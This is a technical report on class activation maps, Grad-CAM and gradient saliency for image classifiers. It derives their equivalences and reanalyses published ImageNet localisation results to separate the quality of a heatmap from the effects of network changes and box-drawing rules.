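Class A is "tiger cat", with weights of 1 for faces and 0.5 for stripes. Class B is "zebra", with weights of −1 and 2. The two CAMs are

$$M_A = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & 1\\ 0 & 1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_B = \begin{pmatrix} -4 & 4\\ 0 & 4\end{pmatrix}.$$

The cells of the class activation maps add up to 6 for class A and 4 for class B. Pooling the feature maps first gives the same scores. Both feature maps sum to 4, so class A gets 4 + 2 = 6 and class B gets −4 + 8 = 4.

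The maximum of both maps is 4, so Zhou and colleagues' 20% rule for drawing a box sets the threshold at 0.8. For "tiger cat", three cells pass and touch one another, and the box covers the whole grid, including the empty cell at the bottom left. For "zebra", the box covers the right half. Raising the threshold to 30% would shrink the cat's box to the top left quarter, because the evidence from each body cell is only a quarter as strong as the evidence from the face. (The example skips the usual step of enlarging the map first.)

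### Changes to the network

The derivation requires a network that computes class scores directly from pooled feature maps. Zhou and colleagues adapted three classifiers, AlexNet, VGGnet and GoogLeNet, by removing all layers, including any fully connected ones, between a late convolutional layer and the output. They then added a convolutional layer with 1,024 3 × 3 filters, followed by global average pooling and a single linear layer, and continued training on the ILSVRC images. Training from scratch gave similar results.

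Zhou and colleagues chose where to cut the networks partly to obtain a finer grid, because they had found that localisation improved when the last feature maps had a higher resolution. After the cut, these maps were 13 by 13 in AlexNet and 14 by 14 in VGGnet and GoogLeNet. The original GoogLeNet already used average pooling, but its last feature maps are only 7 by 7. On an image of 224 by 224 pixels, the change reduces the width of a cell from 32 pixels to 16. The original GoogLeNet classified better than the modified one but localised worse. Zhou and colleagues attribute the worse localisation to the coarse grid, which is plausible, but the two networks also differ in depth and in the added layer.

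These changes raised top-1 classification error from 31.2% to 33.4% for VGGnet, from 31.9% to 35.0% for GoogLeNet, and from 42.6% to 51.1% for AlexNet. Adding two convolutional layers to AlexNet reduced its error to 44.9%.

### Average pooling or max pooling

A network could also use max pooling, which reduces each feature map to its largest value. Earlier work had used max pooling to find a single point on an object, but Zhou and colleagues argued that averaging encourages a network to find the object's full extent. If a feature map of four cells has a 4 in one cell and zeros elsewhere, its maximum is 4 and its average is 1. If the network then learns to respond to a second part of the object with a 3 in another cell, the maximum stays at 4 while the average rises to 1.75. During training, average pooling therefore rewards the network for detecting additional parts, whereas max pooling rewards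 only the strongest response.

Zhou and colleagues tested this by training the modified GoogLeNet with each kind of pooling. Average pooling gave a top-5 localisation error of 43.00% and a top-1 localisation error of 56.40%, compared with 45.26% and 57.78% for max pooling. The network with max pooling also classified slightly worse, with a top-5 classification error of 13.9% against 13.2%, so better maps may not account for the entire difference in localisation. The result supports the argument, but the gap is modest and comes from one architecture.

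Bae, Noh and Kim (2020) argue in *Rethinking Class Activation Mapping for Weakly Supervised Object Localization* that average pooling leads to larger weights for feature maps that are active in only a small area. Suppose a face detector responds in one cell and a body detector responds equally strongly in 50. The average of the body's feature map is then 50 times as high. If both maps contribute the same amount to the class score, the face detector's weight must be 50 times as large, so its cell in the CAM is 50 times as high as each body cell. The body then reaches only 2% of the maximum, and the 20% rule removes it. Bae and colleagues also found negative weights on activations inside the object, and considered the map's maximum an unstable reference for a threshold. They proposed averaging only over sufficiently active cells, setting negative weights to zero, and replacing the maximum with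 a percentile.

### Grad-CAM

Grad-CAM obtains the weights without changing the network. Selvaraju and colleagues compute the derivative of the class score with respect to every cell of a feature map and average it over the $Z$ cells:

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y}\frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)}, \qquad L_c(x,y) = \mathrm{ReLU}\Bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k^c f_k(x,y)\Bigr).$$

The averages $\alpha_k^c$ replace CAM's weights. Like gradient saliency, they come from a linear approximation, but this one covers only the layers above the feature maps and has a single weight for each map. Those layers can be anything differentiable, such as several fully connected layers or a captioning module, and the backward pass stops at the feature maps.

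The final ReLU removes negative cells, which Selvaraju and colleagues think are likely to belong to other classes. Leaving it out raised top-1 localisation error from 59.65% to 74.98% in their ablation tests. This may seem odd, since a threshold at 15% of the maximum would discard negative cells anyway. The explanation is probably how the map is rescaled. Kim and colleagues describe two ways of fitting a map to the range from 0 to 1. One sets negative values to zero and divides by the maximum. The other, which they associate with Grad-CAM, moves the lowest value to 0 and the highest to 1. The second method turns the "zebra" map into

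$$\begin{pmatrix} 0 & 1\\ 0.5 & 1\end{pmatrix}.$$

The bottom left cell contains no evidence for any class, but it now passes the threshold and stretches the box over the whole grid. Applying a ReLU before rescaling prevents this. The method of pooling the gradients mattered far less, and using their maximum instead of their average gave an error of 59.96%.

In a network with global average pooling, Grad-CAM is the same as CAM up to scale and the final ReLU. If the network takes true averages, its class score is

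$$S_c = \sum_k w_k^c\,\frac{1}{Z}\sum_{x,y} f_k(x,y), \qquad\text{so}\qquad \frac{\partial S_c}{\partial f_k(x,y)} = \frac{w_k^c}{Z}.$$

The right-hand side does not contain $x$ or $y$, so the derivative has the same value in every cell of a feature map. Its average is that value, and therefore

$$\alpha_k^c = \frac{w_k^c}{Z}, \qquad L_c(x,y) = \frac{1}{Z}\,\mathrm{ReLU}\bigl(M_c(x,y)\bigr).$$

Rescaling the map for display or thresholding removes the factor $1/Z$. The result holds for many common networks. *Use HiResCAM instead of Grad-CAM for faithful explanations of convolutional neural networks* (Draelos and Carin, 2020) lists ResNets, GoogLeNet and DenseNets among the networks with the required ending.

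It does not hold for the original VGG-16, where several fully connected layers follow the feature maps. The derivative there varies from cell to cell, and averaging discards that variation. Draelos and Carin showed that Grad-CAM can then highlight cells the network did not use.

Selvaraju and colleagues also combined Grad-CAM with guided backpropagation to recover fine detail. Their method, Guided Grad-CAM, enlarges the Grad-CAM map to the size of the photograph by bilinear interpolation and multiplies it, pixel by pixel, by the guided backpropagation map. They also tried deconvolution in place of guided backpropagation, but found its maps noisier. In the photograph of a boxer and a tiger cat, the product for "tiger cat" shows the cat's stripes and leaves out the dog. The Grad-CAM map limits the product to the cat, and the stripes come from guided backpropagation. But the guided backpropagation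 maps for "cat" and "dog" were nearly identical, so the stripes are not necessarily the features that made the network predict "tiger cat".

### A gradient with no location

The proof has a consequence for gradient saliency. At the last convolutional layer, the gradient contains no information about where the object is. In the example, where the pooling is a plain sum, the derivative of the "tiger cat" score is 1 in all four cells of the first feature map and 0.5 in all four cells of the second. Taking the largest magnitude across feature maps, as gradient saliency does across colour channels, gives a flat map for either class:

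| Map at the last convolutional layer (top row / bottom row) | Class A, "tiger cat" | Class B, "zebra" |
|---|---|---|
| Gradient, largest magnitude | 1, 1 / 1, 1 | 2, 2 / 2, 2 |
| Input-times-gradient, summed over feature maps | 4, 1 / 0, 1 | −4, 4 / 0, 4 |
| CAM | 4, 1 / 0, 1 | −4, 4 / 0, 4 |
| Grad-CAM | 4, 1 / 0, 1 | 0, 4 / 0, 4 |

Multiplying each derivative by its activation and summing over the feature maps gives $\sum_k w_k^c f_k(x,y)$, which is the CAM. The gradient depends on the class but is the same at every position, so the information about location comes from the activations. *Generalizing GradCAM for Embedding Networks* (2024) derives the same uniform gradient for networks that end in average pooling and a linear layer and output an embedding, a list of numbers for comparing images.

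CAM is therefore a backpropagation attribution that stops at the last convolutional layer. Draelos and Carin write that CAM "may be considered a gradient-based method", since its weights are the gradient of the score. *Ground Truth Evaluation of Neural Network Explanations with CLEVR-XAI* similarly treats Grad-CAM as a variation of input-times-gradient in which the gradient is averaged over positions first.

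Stopping at the feature maps helps because the rest of the network is linear. Input-times-gradient, integrated gradients with a baseline of zero, and the epsilon rule of relevance propagation (as $\varepsilon$ goes to zero) can disagree about pixels, but they give identical attributions for a linear function without a constant term. Ancona and colleagues' limit on attribution methods doesn't apply either. Setting all activations in the top left cell to zero lowers the "tiger cat" score from 6 to 2, and this drop of 4 is exactly the value the CAM assigns to that cell. Setting any group of cells to zero likewise lowers the score by the sum of their CAM values. This holds only for the feature maps. Covering the corresponding square of the photograph would have a different effect, because each cell's receptive field extends beyond that square.

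Gradient saliency propagates this uniform gradient back towards the image. If a ReLU produced the feature maps, the next step of the backward pass sets the gradient to zero wherever a unit was inactive. For "tiger cat", the gradient is then 1 at the top left of the face detector's map and 0.5 in the two right-hand cells of the stripe detector's map. The gradient now varies with location for the first time, but it reflects only which units were active, whereas a CAM also reflects how strongly each unit responded. The filters and ReLUs in earlier layers add finer detail to the gradient, and pooling adds artefacts.

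The flat gradient also explains why some newer methods give the same results as Grad-CAM. XGrad-CAM replaces the plain average of the gradient with one that gives more weight to cells with high activations. The two averages are equal when the gradient is constant across cells. *Beyond Softmax* (Oh and Noh, 2025) reports identical scores for the two methods on ResNet-50, which has global average pooling, and different scores on VGG-16.

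A gap between published CAM and Grad-CAM results is not evidence that one formula is better if the results come from different versions of the network. On ImageNet, Oh and Noh report known-class localisation accuracy of 60.8% for CAM and 55.3% for Grad-CAM, both on ResNet-50. But classification accuracy is 73.9% for CAM and 69.0% for Grad-CAM, so the two versions of the network must differ.

### Other ways to choose the weights

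Most later methods keep the weighted sum and change how they obtain the weights. *Class Activation Mapping in Explainable Computer Vision*, a review from August 2026, covers 57 papers on such methods and writes their common form as $h\bigl(\sum_k \alpha_k^c f_k\bigr)$, where $h$ is usually a ReLU. Score-CAM uses each enlarged feature map as a mask on the photograph and takes the network's score for the masked image as the weight. Ablation-CAM removes one feature map at a time and bases its weight on how much the score drops. Both avoid gradients but need many passes through the network, whereas Grad-CAM needs one forward and one backward pass. LayerCAM keeps a separate positive gradient for each cell, which makes it more useful at earlier layers.

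According to the review, no weighting rule combines faithfulness, high resolution, low computation time and applicability to every model. Newer methods don't consistently beat older ones, even when one paper tests them all under the same conditions, and papers differ in target layers, thresholds and measures. The review still recommends Grad-CAM and closely related methods as the fastest and most convenient tools for a first look at a network. If the network uses global average pooling, the weights for this first look can be read directly from the final layer.

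### Upsampling adds no detail

A 14-by-14 CAM contains 196 values. Stretching it over a 224-by-224-pixel image produces 50,176 values, but the added ones are only weighted averages of neighbouring cells.

Interpolation also determines where the edge of a box falls. Suppose one cell has the map's maximum value of 4, its neighbour has 0, and their centres are 16 pixels apart. The interpolated value then drops below the 20% threshold about 13 pixels from the first centre. The animal's outline and other edges in the photograph don't affect that position. An error of a few pixels hardly changes the IoU for a large object, but it can determine whether the box for a small or thin one passes. Selvaraju and colleagues suspect that low resolution is why Grad-CAM failed to highlight very thin bicycles in one of their tests.

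A map needs more cells to show real detail. In *Improving Context-Shift Robustness of Convolutional Networks via Context-Regularized Cross-Entropy*, Setpal and Liu (2026) double the resolution of ResNet-50's maps from 7 by 7 to 14 by 14 by moving the filters of its last downsampling layer one cell at a time instead of two. Like Zhou and colleagues' changes to GoogLeNet, this alters the network, which then needs further training.

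### Changes that the softmax cancels

CAM splits up a class score, but the network's prediction depends only on the differences between scores. Adding the same amount to every score leaves the softmax probabilities as they were. Oh and Noh use this to show that two networks with identical predictions can have very different CAMs. If the final layer's weight for feature map $k$ increases by $\delta$ for every class, then

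$$S_c' = S_c + \delta F_k, \qquad M_c'(x,y) = M_c(x,y) + \delta f_k(x,y).$$

All the scores move together, so the probabilities don't change, but every CAM gains a copy of the feature map.

In the example, suppose the weight for stripes falls by 1 for both classes, to −0.5 for "tiger cat" and 1 for "zebra". The CAMs become

$$M_A' = \begin{pmatrix} 4 & -1\\ 0 & -1\end{pmatrix}, \qquad M_B' = \begin{pmatrix} -4 & 2\\ 0 & 2\end{pmatrix}.$$

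The scores are now 2 and 0 instead of 6 and 4, but the probability of "tiger cat" is still 0.88. The cat's box has shrunk from the whole grid to the top left quarter, and stripes that counted in favour of "tiger cat" now count against it. Oh and Noh call this reversal "sign collapse".

Kim and colleagues raised a narrower version of this problem in 2021, in which every cell of the map changes by the same constant. Rescaling the map using its lowest and highest values removes that constant, but cannot remove a change in the shape of a feature map. Setpal and Liu prove the most general version, that adding the same grid of any values to every class's map leaves the prediction unchanged.

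Their remedy is to subtract one class's map from another's, since whatever was added to both disappears. In the example, the difference is the same before and after the change of weights:

$$M_A - M_B = M_A' - M_B' = \begin{pmatrix} 8 & -3\\ 0 & -3\end{pmatrix}.$$

Its cells add up to 2, the difference between the two scores, and the softmax probabilities depend only on this difference. To compare a class with all the others at once, Setpal and Liu subtract the average map over all classes from that class's map. *Not Just a Black Box* had proposed the equivalent correction for weights in 2016, subtracting each weight's average over the classes.

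Starting from the probability instead of the class score also solves the problem. *CAMs as Shapley Value-based Explainers* (2025) shows that Grad-CAM then combines the differences between the chosen class's map and the maps of the other classes. With global average pooling, and before the ReLU, the map is proportional to

$$P_c\sum_k P_k\,(M_c - M_k),$$

so the classes with the highest probabilities count most in the comparison. This partly reverses the case for using scores: because a probability also depends on the other classes, its map is unaffected by an arbitrary shift.

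A difference map, however, shows why the network prefers one class to another, and it removes the evidence that the two classes share. Subtracting the map for "tabby" from the map for "tiger cat" could erase most of the cat, leaving little to draw a bounding box around. The practical effect is less clear, because the 2026 review reports that Finer-CAM, which explains the difference between a class and similar classes, improved localisation scores on photographs of birds and cars.

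The arbitrary part may also be small in an ordinary trained network. For cross-entropy, the standard training loss, the derivatives with respect to the class scores add up to zero over the classes, so a plain gradient step does not change each feature map's average weight across classes. With 1,000 classes and independent random starting weights centred on zero, that average typically starts at about 3% of the size of a single weight, and weight decay, a common penalty on large weights, shrinks it further. Under these conditions, subtracting the average map should change a CAM very little. This arbitrariness matters more to Setpal and Liu because they train networks to keep the map's values low in the background, and a network could satisfy such a penalty by shifting all its maps without changing its predictions.

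Oh and Noh instead copied the classification layers into a second branch and computed the maps from it. This branch makes a separate yes-or-no prediction for each class, so a shared shift would change its output. Known-class localisation accuracy for CAM on ImageNet rose from 60.8% to 62.7% with ResNet-50 and from 57.7% to 60.1% with InceptionV3, but stayed at about 59.5% with VGG-16. For Grad-CAM, it rose from 49.0% to 59.4% with VGG-16 and fell slightly with the other two networks.

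The new branch also set negative weights to zero, as Bae and colleagues had proposed for ordinary CAM. Without that step, its CAMs were worse than the original ones, with accuracies of 50.2% with ResNet-50 and 53.9% with VGG-16. Oh and Noh's ablation did not include the softmax weights with negative values set to zero, so it cannot show how much of the improvement for CAM came from removing the shift. The clearest evidence for the new branch is Grad-CAM on VGG-16, where accuracy rose to 56.9% even with the negative weights left in.

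## Which method localised better in the first ImageNet comparisons?

CAM had the lowest localisation errors when Zhou and colleagues compared it with gradient saliency in the 2015 paper that introduced CAM. But most of the CAMs came from networks they had modified and retrained, while the saliency maps came from the original networks. On GoogLeNet, the one network for which they reported both kinds of map, the errors differed by only about one percentage point.

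The errors below are percentages of the ILSVRC validation images. The modified networks are the versions adapted for CAM, which Zhou and colleagues call GoogLeNet-GAP, VGGnet-GAP and AlexNet-GAP.

| Network | Heatmap | Top-1 localisation error | Top-5 localisation error |
|---|---|---|---|
| GoogLeNet, modified | CAM | 56.40 | 43.00 |
| GoogLeNet, original | CAM | 60.09 | 49.34 |
| GoogLeNet, original | Gradient saliency | 61.31 | 50.55 |
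| VGGnet, modified | CAM | 57.20 | 45.14 |
| VGGnet, original | Gradient saliency | 61.12 | 51.46 |
| AlexNet, modified | CAM | 67.19 | 52.16 |
| AlexNet, modified, two extra layers | CAM | 63.75 | 49.53 |
| AlexNet, original | Gradient saliency | 65.17 | 52.64 |
| Network in Network, original | CAM | 65.47 | 54.19 |

On GoogLeNet, CAM on the modified network has a lower localisation error than gradient saliency, by 4.9 points at top-1 and 7.6 at top-5. On VGGnet, the differences are 3.9 and 6.3 points. AlexNet is an exception at top-1, where gradient saliency has the lower error by two points, although Zhou and colleagues write that their networks outperform all the baselines. CAM has the lower top-1 error on AlexNet only in the version with two extra convolutional layers.

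### CAM and saliency on the same network

CAM also works on the original GoogLeNet, though at half the mapping resolution of the modified version. There it beats gradient saliency by 1.2 points at both top-1 and top-5. Switching to the modified GoogLeNet lowers CAM's error by a further 3.7 points at top-1 and 6.3 at top-5. The change of network therefore accounts for about three quarters of the top-1 gap and five sixths of the top-5 gap.

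The table has no result for gradient saliency on the modified GoogLeNet, so it can't show whether the modifications improve CAM in particular or any heatmap computed from the network. A finer grid should help CAM more, because a gradient map already has a value for every pixel. But the modifications also removed a max-pooling layer, which might have made the gradients less speckled.

The 1.2-point difference is probably not due to the choice of validation photographs, because with 50,000 images the standard error of each percentage is only about 0.2 points. But the difference is small compared with the effect of choices unrelated to the heatmap's formula. When Selvaraju and colleagues evaluated Grad-CAM on ten crops of each photograph instead of one, its top-1 error fell from 59.65% to 56.51%.

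A rougher comparison is between CAM on Network in Network, the design that introduced global average pooling, and gradient saliency on the original AlexNet. The two networks classify about equally well, with top-1 classification errors of 41.9% and 42.6%, but CAM localises slightly worse, by 0.3 points at top-1 and 1.6 at top-5. This is weak evidence because the architectures differ, but it does not suggest that CAM has a large advantage on unmodified networks.

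### Separating localisation from classification

The modified networks' poorer classification raises their localisation error even if their heatmaps are better. The published errors are enough to correct for this. A top-1 success requires both the right class and a good box, so dividing the success rate for localisation by the success rate for classification gives the share of correctly classified images that also have a correct box:

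$$\text{share boxed correctly} = \frac{100 - \text{localisation error}}{100 - \text{classification error}}.$$

Dividing localisation accuracy by classification accuracy gives the share of correctly classified images in which the method also localised the object correctly. For GoogLeNet, this share is 67% (43.60/65.0) for CAM on the modified network. On the original network, it is 59% (39.91/68.1) for CAM and 57% (38.69/68.1) for gradient saliency. For AlexNet, it is 67% (32.81/48.9) for CAM on the modified network and 61% (34.83/57.4) for gradient saliency on the original.

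The same calculation at top-5 gives the share of images boxed correctly among those whose true class is one of the five guesses. All of these shares were calculated for this report from the error tables in the paper by Zhou and colleagues and do not appear in the paper itself.

| Network and heatmap | Top-1 classification error | Share boxed correctly, top-1 | Share boxed correctly, top-5 |
|---|---|---|---|
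| GoogLeNet, modified, CAM | 35.0 | 67% | 66% |
| VGGnet, modified, CAM | 33.4 | 64% | 62% |
| AlexNet, modified, CAM | 51.1 | 67% | 65% |
| AlexNet, modified, two extra layers, CAM | 44.9 | 66% | 64% |
| GoogLeNet, original, CAM | 31.9 | 59% | 57% |
| Network in Network, original, CAM | 41.9 | 59% | 57% |
| GoogLeNet, original, saliency | 31.9 | 57% | 56% |
| VGGnet, original, saliency | 31.2 | 57% | 55% |
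| AlexNet, original, saliency | 42.6 | 61% | 59% |

After the correction, CAM is ahead on AlexNet too, so it trailed saliency there at top-1 because the modified network classified poorly. For GoogLeNet, the top-1 gap between CAM on the modified network and saliency widens to 10 points, but it is only about 2 points when both maps come from the original network. At top-1, the modified networks all score between 64% and 67%, while everything else, including CAM on the two unmodified networks, scores between 57% and 61%. Changing the network therefore makes a bigger difference in this table than switching between CAM and saliency.

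The calculation assumes that the two error tables use the same class predictions. It also leaves out the misclassified images, whose objects may be harder to localise. *Hide-and-Seek* (Singh and Lee, 2017) provides the figures to check this. Singh and Lee trained modified versions of GoogLeNet and AlexNet on photographs with randomly hidden patches, so that a network could not always rely on, for instance, a dog's face. They measured both known-class accuracy and top-1 accuracy.

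With hidden patches 32 pixels wide, their GoogLeNet classified 70.70% of images correctly, with a top-1 localisation accuracy of 45.21% and a known-class accuracy of 60.29%. It therefore boxed the object correctly in 45.21/70.70 = 64% of the images it classified correctly, but in only (60.29 − 45.21)/29.30 = 51% of those it misclassified. Their AlexNet also gives 64% and 51%.

The correction slightly favours a network that classifies fewer images correctly, because the ones it gets right are easier to box. The modified AlexNet correctly classifies 8.5 percentage points fewer images than the original. If it had also classified those images correctly and boxed half of them correctly, its share of correct boxes would fall from 67% to about 65%, still above the 61% for gradient saliency.

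### The test set and the 2013 saliency entry

On the ILSVRC test set, CAM on the modified GoogLeNet had a top-5 localisation error of 42.9%, against 46.4% for gradient saliency. Simonyan and colleagues obtained the saliency result in the 2013 competition with their own network. In ImageNet's *Results of ILSVRC2013*, it is one of two entries in the localisation task, and the team describes it as a preliminary version of the method.

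The results page also lists the team's top-5 classification errors, which were 17.7% for the single convolutional network that produced the saliency maps and 15.2% for its combination with a second classifier. Among images whose class was in its five guesses, the localisation entry correctly boxed the object in 65% (53.6/82.3) if those guesses came from the single network, or 63% if they came from the combination.

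The CAM paper gives no classification error on the test set, but the validation error of 13.2% should be close, since the localisation errors on the two sets differ by only 0.1 points. Using that figure, CAM correctly localised the object in 57.1/86.8 = 66% of the images that were classified correctly. The 3.5-point gap on the test set therefore comes largely from GoogLeNet's better classification. The 2013 saliency entry drew boxes nearly as well as CAM did on the modified GoogLeNet, despite using an older network.

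This casts doubt on the saliency results in the validation table, where the top-5 shares are only 55% to 59%. AlexNet is the closest of those networks to the one used in 2013. Its top-5 classification error is 19.5%, less than two points higher than the 2013 network's, but its localisation error with saliency is 52.64%, more than six points higher. The version of gradient saliency that Zhou and colleagues tested seems to have been weaker than the original.

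The reason is hard to trace, because they give no details beyond citing the method. Simonyan and colleagues averaged their saliency maps over ten crops of each photograph, which might have helped. They had also trained their network on images with random parts set to zero, much as Singh and Lee did later to improve localisation. Singh and Lee found that hiding 32-pixel patches raised known-class accuracy for CAM on AlexNet from 54.90% to 58.75%. Zeroing could have improved the 2013 saliency maps in a similar way, though nobody tested that network without it.

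Zhou and colleagues also report a lower test error for CAM, 37.1%, which they compare with 34.2% for an AlexNet trained on annotated boxes. They reached 37.1% by changing how they used their five guesses, drawing one tight and one loose box for each of the two highest-scoring classes and one loose box for the third. This gave them a second attempt at locating the two most probable classes but left no guesses for the fourth and fifth.

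The change lowered the error by 5.8 points, more than the gap between CAM and the 2013 entry. A saliency system could also submit two boxes for a class, so 42.9% is the fairer figure to compare with 46.4%. Zhou and colleagues adopted the rule after seeing better results on the validation set, so it also benefited from annotated boxes. Choe and colleagues call this implicit full supervision, and argue that differences in how much of it methods received are one reason why much of the reported progress between 2016 and 2019 was illusory.

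### Grad-CAM on the unmodified VGG-16

Selvaraju and colleagues reported the following top-1 and top-5 validation errors for Grad-CAM and earlier methods on VGG-16. The last column is calculated here using the same correction as before.

| Heatmap | Localisation error | Classification error | Share boxed correctly |
|---|---|---|---|
| Grad-CAM | 56.51 / 46.41 | 30.38 / 10.89 | 62% / 60% |
| Gradient saliency | 61.12 / 51.46 | 30.38 / 10.89 | 56% / 54% |
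| Contrastive excitation backpropagation | 70.92 / 63.04 | 30.38 / 10.89 | 42% / 41% |
| CAM (modified network) | 57.20 / 45.14 | 33.40 / 12.20 | 64% / 62% |

Grad-CAM has a lower top-1 error than CAM, but the correction reverses their order, giving 62% for Grad-CAM (43.49/69.62) and 64% for CAM (42.80/66.60). Grad-CAM's 0.7-point advantage therefore comes from leaving the classifier intact, which is useful in a working system but doesn't mean that its heatmaps produce better boxes.

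Grad-CAM's lead over gradient saliency is larger, at 4.6 points for top-1 and 5.1 for top-5, and Grad-CAM required no retraining. VGG-16's last feature maps are 14 by 14, so Grad-CAM had a finer grid than CAM did on the original GoogLeNet. This would fit the idea that mapping resolution, rather than retraining, explains most of the improvement in the modified networks.

However, the saliency errors match those of Zhou and colleagues to the second decimal place, so they are almost certainly the same measurements. Singh and Lee also list accuracies for saliency that correspond exactly to the 2015 errors. Three papers thus appear to rely on a single set of runs, which was probably weaker than the original method. (The saliency share for VGG-16 is 56% here and 57% in the earlier table only because the two papers give slightly different classification errors.)

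The number of crops also affects the comparison. Grad-CAM's single-crop error is only 1.5 points below the saliency result, and this smaller difference would be the fairer comparison if the saliency maps came from single crops.

A longer version of the Grad-CAM paper, Selvaraju (2016), adds results for AlexNet and GoogLeNet. On AlexNet, Grad-CAM has a top-1 localisation error of 68.3% and a top-5 error of 56.6%. The paper's table has no saliency result for AlexNet, but the 2015 errors for gradient saliency are lower, at 65.17% and 52.64%. The two copies of AlexNet have slightly different top-1 classification errors (44.2% for Grad-CAM and 42.6% for saliency), but this doesn't account for the difference. Of the images classified correctly, Grad-CAM localises 31.7/55.8 = 57% correctly and gradient saliency 61%.

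Gradient saliency therefore localises better than Grad-CAM on AlexNet but worse on VGG-16. AlexNet's last feature maps are 13 by 13, almost as fine as VGG-16's, so a coarse grid cannot explain the reversal. The AlexNet comparison combines runs from two research groups, so differences in how they drew boxes or used crops might explain it.

For GoogLeNet, Selvaraju reports the same two errors for both Grad-CAM and CAM, 60.09% and 49.34%. Similar errors are expected because the two maps are nearly equivalent on this network, but the two papers state different thresholds, which would normally change at least a few boxes. The exact match suggests that the Grad-CAM result was carried over from the 2015 table. If so, it doesn't independently confirm CAM's small lead over saliency.

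### Unequal ways of drawing the box

CAM and Grad-CAM boxes come from thresholding the heatmap, while saliency boxes come from a colour segmentation that uses the heatmap only as a starting point. Selvaraju and colleagues describe the segmentation as GrabCut, an algorithm related to the GraphCut of the original method.

The segmentation probably helped gradient saliency, whose speckled maps are hard to threshold directly. CAM's lead might therefore have been larger if both methods had used plain thresholds. But colour segmentation might also have improved CAM's boxes by fitting its coarse heatmaps to the edges of the object. Neither Zhou and colleagues nor Selvaraju and colleagues report results for CAM with segmentation or saliency with a plain threshold, so readers cannot use their tables to separate the quality of a heatmap from the effect of segmentation.

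The results for excitation backpropagation suggest that a box-drawing procedure can suit a heatmap very badly. On AlexNet, Selvaraju reports a top-1 localisation error of 92.6% for the contrastive version, so only 13% (7.4/55.8) of the correctly classified images had a correct box. On VGG-16 the share was 42%. Contrastive maps keep only the evidence that favours one class over the rest, which may leave regions much smaller than the object.

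The tables are good evidence that CAM on a modified network localised objects better than the version of gradient saliency tested in 2015. They also show that a network trained only on labels can produce acceptable boxes for about two thirds of the images it classifies correctly. They are much weaker evidence that CAMs contain more accurate information about location than pixel gradients do. With the network held fixed, the lead is small on GoogLeNet, each method leads on one of VGG-16 and AlexNet, and in 2016 Zhang and colleagues obtained the opposite order for CAM and gradient saliency.

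A low localisation error is also weak evidence that a method can tell classes apart, since most ImageNet photographs contain objects of only one class. When Selvaraju and colleagues used the ReLU rule from guided backpropagation to compute Grad-CAM's weights, the maps became less specific to the chosen class, but the single-crop error fell slightly, from 59.65% to 59.14%.

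## Why do other localisation tests rank the methods differently?

In 2016 Zhang and colleagues compared heatmaps on the original GoogLeNet and found that gradient saliency gave more accurate boxes than CAM. When the methods were given the true class, gradient saliency's box was wrong for 41.6% of the ImageNet validation images and CAM's for 48.1%. Their own method, excitation backpropagation, had the lowest error, at 38.7%, but its contrastive version had one of the highest, at 57.0%. Yet the contrastive version came first in the paper's other main test, which checks only whether the heatmap's highest point falls on the object.

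### Gradients and CAM on the same GoogLeNet

Based on the errors that Zhou and colleagues published for the original GoogLeNet, the box was wrong for about 41% of correctly classified images with CAM and 43% with gradient saliency. At first sight, this error rate barely changed between the two studies for gradient saliency but rose by seven percentage points for CAM.

However, the two sets of figures cover different images. Zhang and colleagues also scored misclassified images, and on such images the share of correct boxes for Singh and Lee's GoogLeNet was about 12 points lower. If the original GoogLeNet has a similar drop, its errors over all images in the 2015 comparison would have been about 45% for CAM and 47% for gradients. This adjustment changes both methods' errors equally, so it can't explain the reversal. But it suggests that gradients improved by five or six points between the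 studies, while CAM worsened by only about three.

CAM's 7-by-7 grid can't explain the reversal either, because both studies used it, but it may explain why CAM did poorly in absolute terms. Singh and Lee measured a known-class error of 41.6% for CAM on their own copy of the modified GoogLeNet, which has a 14-by-14 grid. That is the same as Zhang and colleagues' figure for gradients. The network's training and the box rule also differed, so the finer grid may not account for all of the improvement.

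Zhang and colleagues changed the rule for drawing the box for both methods. Zhou and colleagues had kept the largest connected region above 20% of a CAM's maximum, and had used colour segmentation for gradients. Zhang and colleagues instead keep every pixel above $\alpha\mu$, where $\mu$ is the heatmap's mean value, and draw the tightest box around all of them. They choose $\alpha$ separately for each method on held-out images, trying values from 0 to 10 in steps of 0.5.

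The best threshold was five times the map's mean for gradients and the mean itself for CAM. At most a fifth of a map's pixels can reach five times its mean, so this threshold removes most of a gradient map and leaves only the brightest specks. The box encloses all of them, whether or not they touch. If they are scattered over a dog from nose to tail, the box fits the dog, whereas a box around the largest connected region might cover only one ear.

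Steps of 0.5 times the mean are coarse for CAM. In the earlier four-cell example, the map for "tiger cat" has values of 4, 1, 0 and 1, with a mean of 1.5. A threshold equal to the mean keeps only the face, and lowering it to half the mean adds both body cells. The best threshold for real photographs could lie between two of the values tried.

Fong and Vedaldi (2017), in *Interpretable Explanations of Black Boxes by Meaningful Perturbation*, provide a way to check this. They drew boxes on the ImageNet validation set with three threshold rules, each tuned on held-out images. One keeps pixels above a share of the map's maximum, in steps of 5%. Another keeps the brightest pixels that together hold a chosen share of the map's total heat. The last uses a multiple of the mean. The localisation errors, in percent, were:

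| Heatmap | Share of maximum | Share of total heat | Multiple of mean |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gradient saliency | 46.0 | 43.9 | 41.7 |
| Guided backpropagation | 50.2 | 47.0 | 42.0 |
| Excitation backpropagation | 46.1 | 38.7 | 39.0 |
| Grad-CAM | 48.1 | 48.0 | 47.5 |
| Learned mask | 44.0 | 43.1 | 43.2 |

The learned mask is Fong and Vedaldi's own method, which searches for the smallest region whose blurring makes the class probability collapse.

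Grad-CAM, which is nearly equivalent to CAM on GoogLeNet, scores about the same whichever threshold rule is used, so the coarse steps probably did little to worsen CAM's result. The mean rule improves gradient saliency by 4.3 points and guided backpropagation by 8.2. Much of gradient saliency's lead therefore comes from the choice of threshold, but it is ahead of Grad-CAM under all three rules, by 2.1, 4.1 and 5.8 points.

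Gradients have an error of 46.0% even at the least favourable threshold, slightly below the 47% estimated for the 2015 maps with colour segmentation. This weakens the case that segmentation gave gradients an unfair advantage in the first comparison. It is also consistent with the earlier evidence that the 2015 saliency baseline was weaker than the original method. The three rules differ only in their thresholds, so comparing them doesn't show how much CAM loses when a box has to enclose every bright pixel. Such a box would stretch across the photograph to include a faint second blob in a corner, which Zhou and colleagues' rule would have ignored.

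### A box that ignores the photograph

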